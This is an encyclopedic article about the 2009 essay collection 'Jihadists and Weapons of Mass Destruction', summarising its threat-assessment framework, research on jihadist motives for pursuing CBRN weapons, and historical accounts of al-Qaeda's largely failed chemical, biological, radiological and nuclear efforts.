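# "Jihadists and Weapons of Mass Destruction" (2009), edited by Gary Ackerman and Jeremy Tamsett

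## What is the book, and what did it set out to explain?

*Jihadists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* is a collection of essays on whether militant Islamist groups would want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether they could get and use them. CRC Press, a scientific and technical publisher, published it on February 3, 2009. Gary Ackerman and Jeremy Tamsett edited the book and wrote or co-wrote several of its chapters. Sixteen other specialists in terrorism, arms control and related fields wrote the rest.

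Ackerman and Tamsett both worked in American counterterrorism research. Ackerman was research director of START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland and a Department of Homeland Security Center of Excellence. Tamsett had been project manager for the Global Terrorism Database and was an analyst at the Center for Terrorism and Intelligence Studies, which Ackerman had directed from 2005 to 2008. From 2004 to 2006, Ackerman also ran a program on terrorism with unconventional weapons at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, where much of the book's thinking began.

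The book has 489 pages, plus 33 pages of front matter, most of which is the editors' introduction. Some library catalogues give it the subtitle "A Growing Threat", but the publisher's listing has no subtitle. Its intended readers were professionals, academics and policymakers. In the book, a jihadist is a member of a militant movement that considers violence in the name of Islam a religious duty. Ackerman and Tamsett distinguish jihadists from peaceful Muslims.

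### Why the subject mattered in 2009

On March 20, 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic cult in Japan, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. Jihadists had no part in the attack, but it gave the fear of terrorists with unconventional weapons its modern form. Some experts thought the cult had broken a taboo and that other groups would soon copy it, while others expected terrorists to keep using familiar guns and bombs. Nearly a decade later, in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, Bale and Ackerman (2005) concluded that neither camp had been quite right. The number of incidents had not jumped, but there were growing signs that certain groups were planning such attacks, and the authorities had stopped several apparent plots.

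On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people with hijacked airliners, using no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. The attacks showed that a jihadist group with an international network was willing to kill civilians by the thousand. Ackerman and Pereira (2014) recall in *Jihadists and WMD* that Osama bin Laden had already described acquiring weapons of mass destruction as "a religious duty" in 1998, and that a radical Saudi cleric, Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd, issued a religious ruling in 2003 allowing their use to kill millions.

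Within weeks of September 11, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two US senators, killing five people. In October 2001, Ackerman and Cheryl Loeb, who later wrote the book's chapter on biological weapons, published two newspaper articles, one headlined "Much Ado Over Anthrax" and the other with a headline warning of America's own extremists. The second headline proved apt, since *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) attributes the letters to Bruce Ivins, a lone actor with specialist knowledge and access who worked in the US Army's biodefense research.

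By the end of 2001, a Japanese cult's attack on the Tokyo subway and the anthrax letters, probably sent by an American scientist, had killed 17 people in total. A jihadist network had killed thousands without chemical or biological weapons, and policymakers feared that jihadists would begin to use them.

The Iraq war made "weapons of mass destruction" an everyday phrase. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 largely on the claim that Saddam Hussein's government had such weapons and might pass them to terrorists. Inspectors later found none of the stockpiles the governments had described. In northern Iraq, however, American troops found primitive laboratories where, Ackerman and Jacome report, the jihadist group Ansar al-Islam had experimented with chemicals and toxins. The war thus gave people a reason to distrust official claims about these weapons, but also a little evidence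 that some jihadists were working on them.

The chemical and biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker (2010) wrote that senior officials and the press had almost stopped paying attention to the danger of chemical attack, which had been overshadowed by the nuclear ambitions of Iran and North Korea and by lingering fears of bioterrorism after the anthrax letters. In *Defining Knowledge Gaps within CBRN Terrorism Research* (2009), Ackerman criticized the alarmist scenarios of a sensationalist news media but thought most scholars had stayed level-headed. The book's publisher aligns it with the scholarly work, promising a treatment "devoid of sensationalism."

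### Weapons of mass destruction, or CBRN weapons?

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Many people use "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) as a synonym, and Bale and Ackerman regard this as one of the main obstacles to judging the threat properly.

Part of the trouble is that official US definitions of WMD differ. The military defines them as weapons capable of a high order of destruction, or of destroying large numbers of people. The definition in American criminal law is broader and includes explosives, incendiary charges, missiles and mines, so a conventional bomb can qualify. Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, included large conventional explosives when he spoke to a Senate committee in 1999, but two years later he mentioned only chemical, biological and radiological agents.

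The term "weapons of mass destruction" is imprecise because only a nuclear explosion reliably destroys things on a mass scale. Chemical, biological and radiological agents leave buildings standing, and the number of people they hurt depends on how much is used and how well the attacker can deliver it. Bale and Ackerman suggest "mass casualty weapons" as a more accurate name. They set no minimum number of casualties, but take the toll of September 11 as the rough order of magnitude. In line with the stricter usage in the field, they keep "WMD" for large-scale attacks and use "CBRN" for everything involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, whatever the harm.

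The anthrax letters show why the choice between "CBRN" and "WMD" matters. They were a serious case of bioterrorism, and therefore a CBRN attack. But whoever sent them did not intend to cause massive casualties and could not have done so by mail, and Bale and Ackerman think it counterproductive to call them a WMD incident.

The same choice greatly changes how large the threat appears across the whole record. Ackerman and Jacome, drawing on a University of Maryland database, count 517 cases since 1990 in which non-state actors pursued CBRN weapons or tried to use them. They also find that no such actor has ever carried out an unequivocal WMD attack. The two findings measure somewhat different things, since the 517 cases include plots that never reached the point of attack, and many of the plotters may well have hoped for mass casualties. Still, a report of 517 "WMD cases" suggests a much greater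 danger than a report of no WMD attacks.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest to acquire, which makes nuclear terrorism a "low probability, high consequence" event. Bale and Ackerman object that many scholars and officials had also applied this description to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A crude attack with toxic chemicals is far more likely than a nuclear attack and far less deadly.

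None of this makes small attacks trivial. After the Tokyo attack, 5,510 people went to medical facilities, and more than 4,400 of them had no symptoms of exposure to nerve agent. The Oklahoma City bombing in the same year killed 168 people, fourteen times as many as the Tokyo attack, but produced no similar crowd of "worried well." Bale and Ackerman attribute the contrast to the special dread that invisible agents cause. Two events are thin evidence for that, and part of the explanation is surely that a person near a bomb usually knows whether it has hurt him. Either explanation supports their practical worry that officials who call every small chemical incident a weapon of mass destruction add to the fear that terrorists are trying to create.

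The 2009 book uses both WMD and CBRN. Its title contains "weapons of mass destruction", and six of its fifteen chapter titles use WMD. The chapter on chemical weapons opens by explaining why CBRN is the more useful term, and the statistical chapter and one appendix use CBRN in their titles.

### Threat as motive and capability

The report by Bale and Ackerman, a literature review, is the clearest forerunner of the book's method. In about nine weeks in the summer of 2004, a team at the Monterey center collected and assessed published work on why terrorists might use unconventional weapons and whether they could. The team found the literature lopsided, with a great deal on capabilities and little on motives. Bale opened his chapter of the 2009 book with the same complaint in nearly the same words.

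Their remedy was a form of threat assessment, meaning a judgment of danger that combines what an adversary wants to do with what it is able to do. They put it as a formula:

**Likelihood of threat = motivations × capabilities**

Because the formula multiplies the two factors, the threat is zero if either factor is zero. A group that wants a nuclear weapon but has no way to get one poses no nuclear threat for the time being, and neither does a group of capable engineers who don't want to build one. Bale and Ackerman were most concerned about the mistake of inferring the wish from the ability. Their example is the "dirty bomb," a device that scatters radioactive material. Analysts had focused on how easy one might be to make and had neglected to ask whether it would serve a particular group's aims or whether the group's ideology would permit indiscriminate contamination.

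They also thought analysts overstated capability. Having a dangerous substance falls far short of being able to cause mass casualties with it, and non-state groups' attempts up to then had been primitive and inefficient.

Bale and Ackerman called their own formula "far too simplistic," and their examples show that motive and capability affect each other. Leaders who become fixated on a biological attack may postpone other operations and put everything into acquiring the capability. Capability can also shape motive, since a group that happens to include several computer experts may come to prefer cyberattacks. A fuller version of the formula also includes how much the defender values the target and how vulnerable it is. Vulnerability in turn affects motive, because a well-protected target is less tempting.

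In this scheme, a group's motive has several components. One is its ideology, which defines who its enemies are and what it may do to them. Another is its operational objectives, both overall and for a given attack. A third is the psychological propensities of its members, especially its leaders, which shape how the organization behaves and are also shaped by it.

The 2004 review covered every sort of violent group, from separatists and neo-fascists to animal-rights militants, and Islamists were only one branch of one category. It also left out foreign-language sources unless other researchers had cited them, a serious gap because jihadists conduct much of their debate in Arabic. The book covered only jihadists and included a selection of their own statements.

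### The four parts

The first part, "The Jihadists," follows the components of motive fairly closely before turning to capability. Jeffrey Bale's chapter on ideology and strategy is the longest in the book. Mark Dechesne covers psychology, and James Forest and Sammy Salama discuss tactics and the choice of targets. Salama and Edith Bursac then examine jihadists' capabilities and how technical knowledge spreads among them, including through their websites. They cover Shi'i groups as well as Sunni ones such as al-Qaeda.

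"The Agents of Harm" gives each class of weapon its own chapter. Markus Binder and Michael Moodie write on chemical weapons, Cheryl Loeb on biological and toxin weapons, Charles Ferguson on radiological weapons and Charles Blair on nuclear weapons. Blair's chapter is about twice as long as each of the others. The most space therefore goes to the weapons that can do the most harm, although they figure in far fewer cases than chemical agents do. Ackerman and Jacome later counted 400 cases involving chemical agents and 18 involving nuclear ones.

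The section "Countering the Threat" covers government responses. Randall Murch and Tamsett discuss early warning and prevention through law enforcement and intelligence, and Brad Roberts considers what deterrence can contribute. Brian Finlay and Tamsett survey national and international efforts to keep the weapons from jihadists. Patrick Roberts discusses what to do if all these efforts fail, and treats limiting the damage as a counterterrorism strategy in its own right.

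The last part, "The Once and Future Threat," adds quantitative analysis to a book that is mainly qualitative until then. Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer use statistics to study Islamist groups that pursued or used CBRN weapons. Ackerman looks ahead with a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The editors' conclusion follows, then a short postscript on a report that a US government commission released as the book was going to press.

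The book ends with more than fifty pages of appendices. Erin McNerney and Matthew Rhodes compiled the first, a record of al-Qaeda's CBRN activities, and McNerney compiled the second, a selection of jihadist statements and discussions about WMD. Ackerman and Tamsett thus gave readers some of the raw material on both factors in the 2005 formula, covering what jihadists had said they wanted and what they had tried to do about it.

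## Why did the authors think jihadists might want such weapons?

Jeffrey Bale, a specialist in political and religious extremism at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, wrote the book's opening chapter. He thought that judging whether jihadists would use CBRN weapons required first understanding their beliefs and goals. Other chapters address the same question through psychology, tactics and statistics.

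### Bale's case for studying ideology

Bale cited two well-known authorities to support his complaint that motives had been neglected. Jerrold Post, a political psychologist, had warned in 1987 that people who do not understand an adversary's intentions will plan around its technology and give too little weight to its psychology. Bruce Hoffman, a leading scholar of terrorism, had called for more research on how terrorists think, including their "historical consciousness." Bale added that more research was also needed on their ideologies and on what they hope to achieve with their attacks.

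Bale was still making this complaint a decade later. In *Assessing the Risk of Islamist Terrorists Using Human Vectors* (Bale, Hynes and Reidy, 2019), he noted that Michael Levi's book *On Nuclear Terrorism* devoted two pages to terrorists' motives and Daniel Gerstein's *Bioterror in the 21st Century* four. He called CBRN terrorism first and foremost a "demand-side" problem, meaning that it depends mainly on whether groups want the weapons. That is a good reason to give motives more attention in research, but under the formula he and Ackerman had used in 2005, motive is no more important than capability.

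Bale defines an ideology as a structured worldview through which followers understand what is wrong with the world, who is to blame and what to do about it. It filters the information they take in and drives what they do. Extremists tend to divide the world sharply into good and evil and to dehumanize their enemies, which makes large-scale violence easier to justify. Bale finds these traits in extremists of every kind, and most violent groups have never pursued CBRN weapons, so he had to look at what jihadists believe to explain why they in particular might want such weapons.

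### Are al-Qaeda's aims rational?

More than half of the text of Bale's chapter deals with whether al-Qaeda's objectives are truly "rational" or "strategic." Melley (2018) summarized the argument in a *PRISM* review of *The Darkest Sides of Politics, II*, a collection of Bale's work that reprints the chapter. Bale objected to "mirror imaging," in which Western analysts assume that jihadists share their ideas of rationality and security. He argued that jihadists do not recognize sovereign states and ultimately want to subordinate the whole world to Islam. He acknowledged that practical considerations, international norms and the existing balance of power had tempered their views, but he thought it "naïve" to disregard a long-term goal that appeared in so many of their statements and writings. He concluded that no state could hope to compromise with al-Qaeda's core leadership, whose aim was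 to destroy America.

Bale described this view of the world as "authentically Islamic," which is a stronger claim than his argument needs. What jihadists might do depends on their own beliefs, whether or not other Muslims share them or consider them true to Islam.

Jihadists' strategic writing makes them look more familiar to a Western reader. In 2004, the researchers Brynjar Lia and Thomas Hegghammer noticed a new genre of "jihadi strategic studies," whose writers used secular, rational analysis, knew Western sources and criticized their own movement. Brooke (2008), in *Jihadist Strategic Debates before 9/11*, found that many of these habits were much older. He traced them through four cases, including the long argument over whether to fight the "near enemy" (governments at home) or the "far enemy" (in the West), and al-Qaeda's eventual decision to attack the West.

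Bale and Brooke disagree less than it first appears. Bale accepted that terrorists use violence to achieve calculated objectives, and a movement that will never compromise on its goal can still choose its methods carefully. If al-Qaeda's leaders reasoned this way, they would ask whether a chemical attack would serve them better than a truck bomb, and what the drawbacks would be. Practical obstacles and the loss of supporters could then influence their choice of weapon, even though concessions would not satisfy them.

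### What would the weapons be for?

Bale thought the real purpose of a CBRN attack would be its psychological effect on both enemies and supporters. He rejected the assumption that terrorists would use such weapons only to kill many people or cause massive physical damage. His view followed from his general account of terrorism. Most violence involves only a perpetrator and a victim, but terrorism also involves an audience that the perpetrator wants to influence, and the victims matter mainly for what they represent. On this view, even a crude CBRN attack might appeal to a group because of the dread it would cause.

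Melley reports that Bale also concluded, more cautiously, that jihadists' statements about their intentions did not make clear how they would eventually use such weapons. They might keep them as a deterrent, use them on the battlefield or attack strategic targets with them. A group that wanted a weapon as a deterrent could have good reason never to use it, so even strong evidence that al-Qaeda wanted the weapons would not settle whether it planned an attack.

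Mark Dechesne's chapter is titled "Obedience to Divinity? The Psychology of Jihadi WMD Terrorism." Psychologists had identified two common ways terrorists justify killing they would otherwise condemn. Terrorists either present the killing as service to a sacred cause, such as God or the defense of their own people, or regard the victims as evil and less than human. Dechesne and several colleagues also wrote that terrorist groups reward operatives by venerating them as heroes and martyrs. Such rewards mean more when people outside the group share the admiration, so even a devout attacker has a reason to care what other Muslims think.

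James Forest wrote the chapter on tactics and targeting with Sammy Salama. In *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism* (2012), he noted that dozens of high-profile books and reports had presented a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction as virtually certain within a lifetime, and that some observers thought terrorists mainly wanted to kill as many people as possible.

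But a wish to kill many people does not alone explain an interest in CBRN weapons. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman (2023) point out in *Breaking taboos* that conventional weapons kill more people per incident, except in the most extreme cases. A group that cared only about the death toll would usually do better with explosives. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman therefore look to publicity, fear and the breaking of taboos to explain the appeal of CBRN weapons, which is close to Bale's view.

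### What jihadists said in public

Writers most often cite bin Laden's 1998 remark and al-Fahd's May 2003 fatwa (religious ruling) as evidence of intent. Bin Laden spoke of *acquiring* the weapons, while al-Fahd spoke of *using* them against the United States.

Al-Fahd based his argument on reciprocity, citing a Quranic verse that he took to mean "If you are attacked you should attack your aggressor by identical force." He then reported an estimate that American weapons had killed nearly 10 million Muslims, directly or indirectly. A reader who accepts both the principle and the figure has very little reason to object to retaliatory killing on an enormous scale.

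In *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014), Ackerman added a third statement, a 2006 call by Abu Hamza al-Muhajir, the leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, for qualified scientists to help the jihad. This comes closer to a practical step than the other two, since al-Muhajir was trying to recruit people with the skills his group lacked. *Jihadists and WMD* adds that in 2011, after the book appeared, the al-Qaeda ideologue Anwar al-Awlaki approved the use of poisons in densely populated areas. Ackerman thought such statements were more than boasts because al-Qaeda and its affiliates had also reportedly made dozens of attempts to obtain or use these weapons.

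Still, al-Fahd's fatwa is weak evidence of a plan. He was a cleric in Saudi Arabia, and his ruling permitted such attacks but did not order them. Writers often quoted it as proof that al-Qaeda intended a CBRN attack in the West, but few compared it with what jihadists were discussing and doing at the time. Al-Qaeda had never carried out such an attack in the West, and it may have been less interested than the fatwa suggests. The Hudson Institute's *Global Jihad and WMD*, written more than two years after the invasion of Iraq, likewise found no real signs that al-Qaeda or its affiliates planned to use these weapons.

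Chapman, in *Islamic State and Al-Nusra*, found the same gap in a later comparison of two jihadist groups in Syria and Iraq. Both the Islamic State and al-Qaeda's core had said they wanted CBRN weapons, but had said much less about whether or how they would use them. The public statements are therefore good evidence that some leaders wanted the weapons and thought their religion allowed them, but little evidence of when a leader would choose to use one.

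### Would mass killing cost al-Qaeda its supporters?

In the 1970s, the terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins wrote that "terrorists want many witnesses, not many dead." He later described three nontechnical limits on their violence. A group may split over whether to commit mass murder, it may want to change a political system without destroying it, and it may lose the sympathy of the people it claims to represent. During the 1990s, Hoffman and others who saw a "new terrorism" argued that these limits were weakening, particularly for religious terrorists, who sought to satisfy God and had no political constituency to please.

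William Browne, a US Air Force major, tested that claim against al-Qaeda in his master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Constituency Constraints on Violence* (2006). He found that winning support among Muslims was central to al-Qaeda's strategy, but that the Muslims it hoped to win over largely opposed indiscriminate killing and would not support a WMD attack. Browne concluded that al-Qaeda was unlikely to carry out such an attack, because it knew they would object and was pragmatic enough to change its methods.

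Browne's argument is a useful correction to the idea that religious terrorists answer only to God. But fear of losing supporters did not prevent the mass murder of September 11. Browne also assumed that al-Qaeda still functioned as a hierarchy, and a leader who worries about public opinion can restrain only followers who obey him. Browne warned that his answer alone should not determine how much the United States prepared for an attack.

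Events in Iraq gave his argument some support. According to Ackerman and colleagues, when jihadists there added chlorine to vehicle bombs, the chlorine did limited harm, but the attacks turned the Iraqi public even more strongly against them. Chapman points out that how much local opinion restrains a group also depends on where it fights. Al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, needed to convince local Sunnis that its cause was righteous. If it or another part of al-Qaeda concentrated on attacking the West, local opinion would restrain it less.

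### Does religious ideology predict who pursues CBRN weapons?

Bale argued from texts and history. In the book's statistical chapter, "Islamist Use and Pursuit of CBRN Terrorism," Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer used data on groups' behavior. To test whether ideology itself makes a difference, researchers also have to compare Islamist groups with other violent groups, including those that never sought such weapons.

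In *Connections Can Be Toxic* (2012), Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer used public data on terrorist organizations worldwide to see which characteristics were associated with pursuing CBRN weapons. They found no statistically significant relationship between religious ideology and pursuit, although earlier qualitative studies had suggested one. Organizations were more likely to seek the weapons if they had allies or were based in authoritarian countries with relatively strong connections to the rest of the world. START's summary, *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key*, added that larger organizations were more likely to pursue the weapons, while inexperienced ones were less likely to use or try to use them.

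Allies can give a group materials and expertise. They can also pass on arguments for breaking a taboo, so an alliance may affect the group's motives as well as its capability.

In a 2023 study with Nazli Avdan, Asal and Ackerman followed 140 insurgent organizations from 1998 to 2012 and used each one's characteristics in one year to predict its CBRN activity in the next. Religious ideology again made no significant difference, and an organization's size no longer mattered. The predicted probability of CBRN activity was about 25 percentage points higher for organizations with the most allies than for those with the fewest.

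They also found that groups that had attacked cultural heritage sites were more likely to pursue or use CBRN weapons. A group with no allies that had never attacked such a site had less than a 1% chance of CBRN activity the following year. The chance was nearly 50% for a group that had more than ten allies and had attacked a heritage site. Only eight groups had attacked heritage sites, so the second figure is based on very few cases.

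Wesley McCann got the opposite result on ideology. In *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism* (2023), he analyzed several subsamples of a new database that included individuals as well as groups. The strongest predictors of pursuit were acting as an individual, having an Islamic ideology and living in a country with little ethnic division. Islamic groups were also significantly more likely to pursue the weapons. In a companion study covering 1990 to 2016, McCann (2021) found that religious groups in general were more likely to pursue them, even when he left out chemical weapons. A country's wealth and political system explained almost nothing about who pursued the weapons.

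### Why the studies disagree

The studies counted different people. The data behind the 2023 insurgent study include only organizations that fought a government in a conflict that caused at least 25 battle deaths in some year, according to *CBRN Activity and Attacks by Insurgent Organizations* by Asal, Rethemeyer and colleagues (2015). That rule excludes lone individuals and small cells, however strong their beliefs. McCann complained that one existing database contained no group in the United States and seemed to mix insurgency with terrorism. START's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) also warns against treating insurgency and terrorism as the same thing. An insurgent army may want chemical weapons for a battle rather than to frighten a city, as a lone extremist might.

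Including individuals can also bias the results, because it is hard to list every extremist who acted alone with a gun or a bomb. If a database omits many of them but includes nearly everyone who tried to get a poison, acting alone will look like a stronger predictor of CBRN pursuit than it is. This cannot explain McCann's whole result, though, because he also found a link between Islamic ideology and CBRN pursuit among groups.

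The studies also categorized groups differently. Asal and his coauthors compared religious groups with others, while McCann's 2023 article singled out Islamic actors. Suppose that 10% of Islamist groups pursued CBRN weapons and 2% of all other groups did, whether religious or not. If half of the religious groups were Islamist, 6% of religious groups would have pursued them. The gap between Islamist groups and all others would be eight percentage points, but the gap between religious and nonreligious groups would be only four, which could easily fail to reach statistical significance in a small sample.

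Anti-abortion violence is also hard to classify. Researchers usually label it "single-issue" terrorism. When McCann counted it as religious instead, he found that many earlier results lost support. This choice helps explain why he found a link with religion in general. It matters much less to his finding about Islamic ideology, because anti-abortion extremists are in the non-Islamic comparison group under either label.

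A model that compares groups with equal numbers of allies may understate the effect of ideology. Jihadist groups may form alliances because they share beliefs, and may persuade one another that CBRN weapons are permissible. Asal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that a simple label such as "religious" may describe a group's ideology badly. Bale's argument was about particular jihadist doctrines and goals, so a yes-or-no variable for religion cannot really test it.

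Finally, the 2023 insurgent study ends in 2012, before the Islamic State's chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria, while McCann's companion study includes the first years of those attacks. Melley criticized Bale's chapter for missing the rise of the Islamic State and for concentrating on al-Qaeda's core instead of its offshoots and "amateur jihadists." He still found Bale's account of jihadists' ideology and long-term aims relevant in 2018, but an analysis of al-Qaeda's leaders could not show how a group with different priorities would decide whether to seek weapons of mass destruction.

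## What did the book find about jihadists' actual attempts?

By 2009, when the book appeared, jihadists had been trying to obtain CBRN weapons for more than fifteen years, and none of their attempts had come close to the death toll of September 11. In their introduction, Ackerman and Tamsett set the threshold for "WMD" at roughly that scale of harm and ask every author to keep smaller CBRN attacks separate.

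Many of the attempts involved al-Qaeda. Salama and Bursac wrote that its cells and affiliates had reportedly sought biological agents, chemicals, radiological material and uranium since the mid-1990s. The group ran more than one program. Bin Laden and the central leadership oversaw the nuclear and radiological work, according to Dass in *Jihadists’ Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, while bin Laden's deputy, the physician Ayman al-Zawahiri, took charge of anthrax. Camp leaders in Afghanistan had more freedom to work with cruder poisons, but they needed the leadership's approval for an attack. In University of Maryland data for 1990 to 2017, Dass found 48 al-Qaeda incidents, mostly plots, and no successful use of a CBRN agent. He counted the group's Iraqi branch separately, as the forerunner of the Islamic State.

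### Chemical weapons

Binder and Moodie wrote that states' chemical programs had become less of a threat by the end of the twentieth century, but that signs were growing that terrorists, especially jihadists, might make significant use of chemical weapons.

Al-Qaeda's own efforts were small. In Sudan in the early 1990s, bin Laden allegedly asked the Islamist leader Hasan al-Turabi for help getting nerve agents to use against American troops in Saudi Arabia, but no evidence of chemical weapons emerged there. In 1999 the group began a project on crude poisons, code-named "curdled milk," with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The best-known camp involved, Darunta, had only four or five trainees at a time. They tested poisons on dogs and rabbits, and hundreds of papers and news reports later described the tests. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons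 of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, objected that killing caged animals is not chemical warfare.

Al-Qaeda's leaders cancelled at least one plot, so lack of skill does not explain every attack that never took place. In 2003, a cell linked to the group's Saudi branch planned a poison-gas attack in New York. Zawahiri called it off after consulting the leadership council, reportedly because they had "something better in mind." The leaders approved and funded a similar plot in Bahrain, which the Bahraini security services stopped with American help.

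In April 2004, Jordanian authorities stopped a plot by the network of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who later led al-Qaeda in Iraq, to attack Jordan's intelligence headquarters in Amman. The plotters planned to use three trucks carrying nearly 20 tons of chemicals, and Dass says they wanted to cause a huge explosion with a toxic cloud. But Leitenberg obtained the list of chemicals from Jordanian agencies and found that nearly all were for the explosives, with only a very small amount of pesticide. If he is right, the trucks were very large conventional bombs, and the poison would have added little to the death toll.

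Al-Qaeda in Iraq went further than any of these plotters. In a later study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Binder and colleagues counted about 20 attacks between October 2006 and June 2007 with vehicle bombs that also carried chlorine, an industrial chemical used to treat water. The bombers struck homes, marketplaces and other public gatherings.

The explosions killed people, but the chlorine killed few, if any. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, said "nobody is dying from chlorine," as the journalist Peter Bergen reports in CTC Sentinel (2026). Faddis may have slightly overstated this, since a US military spokesman said at the time that he had heard of an old man and some babies dying from the gas, but could not confirm it. One attack on an American base sickened 65 service members, all of whom returned to duty.

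American forces secured chlorine supplies and killed or captured many of the bombers. The campaign was a series of CBRN attacks that fell far short of WMD by the editors' definition. It also served the attackers poorly, because the gas added little to what the explosives could do and, as Ackerman and his colleagues found, turned Iraqis more strongly against them.

Leitenberg also considers the chlorine bombs a failure, but he dates the first to October 2004 and says the attackers used them against coalition forces. He links the attacks to the al-Abud network, a Sunni group that included former members of Saddam Hussein's security services. But he also writes that American investigators had broken up this network by June 2004, so it is unlikely to have started the bombings. The later account by Binder and his colleagues is more convincing on who carried out the 2006–2007 campaign.

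According to Leitenberg, the al-Abud network had recruited two Iraqi chemists, one after the other, starting in late 2003, and asked them to make military chemical agents. Neither was competent, and the network never got a usable weapon. The official American report nevertheless described the network's chemical work as mature and the threat as severe, which Leitenberg says was false.

### Biological weapons

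The most serious known jihadist effort to make a biological weapon was al-Qaeda's anthrax program in Afghanistan. Zawahiri told a colleague that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons' destructive power after Americans repeatedly expressed concern that such weapons would be easy and cheap to produce.

The program began in 1999 with Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani government microbiologist who used his professional contacts to look for equipment and a dangerous strain of anthrax. According to Dass, Ahmed failed to get the strain and produced little more than a crude design for a laboratory. Zawahiri then turned to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied in California and served in his country's army medical corps. Sufaat worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion in October 2001. He later tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the microbiologist he approached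 refused to help, and the authorities arrested Sufaat soon afterward.

Leitenberg, who had studied declassified documents on the program, considered Sufaat, the man al-Qaeda had put in charge, unqualified for microbiological work. Sufaat's practical experience was in testing blood and urine. Leitenberg concluded that Sufaat achieved nothing and that al-Qaeda never had a strain of anthrax that could cause disease.

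Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, had a much higher opinion of the program, which he called "methodical" and "professional," according to the Deccan Herald. The two views are partly compatible, because a program can have disciplined leaders and strict secrecy but incompetent scientists. But the two men also disagree on a crucial fact. Mowatt-Larssen said that al-Qaeda had both a laboratory and a deadly strain of anthrax before September 2001, and had failed only to turn the anthrax into a weapon.

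Dass, like Leitenberg, found that the group never had such a strain. If so, the invasion ended a program that was already failing, but if Mowatt-Larssen was right, it may have stopped al-Qaeda at a much more dangerous stage. Sara Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, takes the more alarming view that "it was almost too late" when US forces reached Afghanistan. The writings on chemical and biological warfare that US forces found in al-Qaeda's compounds confirm its interest but do not show that its scientists could make a weapon.

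In Europe, jihadists were more interested in ricin, a poison from castor beans. Kamel Bourgass, a militant in Britain with links to al-Qaeda, tried to make some in 2003 but never used any. Leitenberg dismisses all reported al-Qaeda efforts of this kind in Europe as "either spurious or trivial."

### Radiological weapons

Charles Ferguson wrote that terrorists might want a radiological weapon because it could harm people's health, exploit their fear of radiation, disrupt their lives and contaminate valuable property. He thought it necessary to learn whether jihadists could obtain the means for an attack before asking whether they had the motive. Bale and Ackerman had criticized this emphasis on means.

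The best-known case is Jose Padilla's. Padilla, an American convert to Islam who trained at an al-Qaeda-affiliated camp, and an accomplice proposed a dirty bomb based on instructions from the internet. Dass reports that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organized the September 11 attacks, rejected the idea as "a little too complicated." He evidently doubted that the plan would work.

It is unclear whether al-Qaeda ever had radioactive material for a dirty bomb. Dass found no evidence that it had succeeded in getting any, though he also cites Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who said the group had material that could be used in a dirty bomb but could not produce a nuclear explosion. Bergen concludes in CTC Sentinel that al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste.

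### Al-Qaeda's search for a nuclear weapon

Charles Blair (2009), in *Jihadists and Nuclear Weapons*, concentrated on two things jihadists might try to get: a finished weapon from a state's arsenal, and the fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) that every nuclear weapon needs. He found no confirmed case of jihadists obtaining either.

The earliest well-documented attempt took place in Khartoum, Sudan, in late 1993 or early 1994. Jamal al-Fadl, a former associate of bin Laden, later testified that he had seen the first stages of a deal in which al-Qaeda would buy uranium, reportedly for $1.5 million. Blair noted that experts generally considered the testimony credible, but nobody knew whether the sale went through. Even a completed sale would not necessarily have given al-Qaeda fissile material, because most uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb.

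In 2000 and 2001, bin Laden and the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, met two former Pakistani nuclear scientists, Mahmood and Abdul Majid. Mahmood was an expert in uranium enrichment and plutonium production. Pakistan had forced him out in 1999 because of his radical views, and he then founded an aid organization that gave the two men cover for their work in Afghanistan. About three weeks before September 11, the two men reportedly discussed nuclear and radiological weapons with bin Laden and Zawahiri around a campfire in Kandahar.

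How much the scientists helped is uncertain. Blair quotes the nuclear analyst David Albright, who thought they had probably supplied a blueprint and could have given useful advice on managing a large nuclear project. Bergen describes a more limited exchange. Mahmood showed bin Laden a sketch of a bomb, and bin Laden claimed, almost certainly falsely, to have fissile material. Pakistani investigators did not resolve the question, because the scientists denied the allegations and their interrogators reportedly treated them with deference. The episode alarmed US officials so much that George Tenet, the CIA director, flew secretly to Pakistan in December 2001.

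Documents recovered in Afghanistan mostly showed a poor understanding of nuclear weapons. Blair, citing the chapter by Salama and Bursac, wrote that jihadists had obtained mostly basic and often grossly inaccurate information. But Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert, said one document contained a fact that was still classified and could not simply have come from the internet.

After 2001 there were regular reports that al-Qaeda was trying to buy nuclear weapons, including three from Russia. Some of these reports may have come from al-Qaeda itself. Aimen Dean, a member of its weapons program who later worked for the British security service MI5, described a deliberate campaign of false rumors, including one that the group already had several warheads. According to Dass, Dean thought that al-Qaeda had never been close to getting a nuclear weapon and that it wanted to send the CIA on a "wild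 goose chase." A long list of reported attempts is therefore weaker evidence of activity than it seems.

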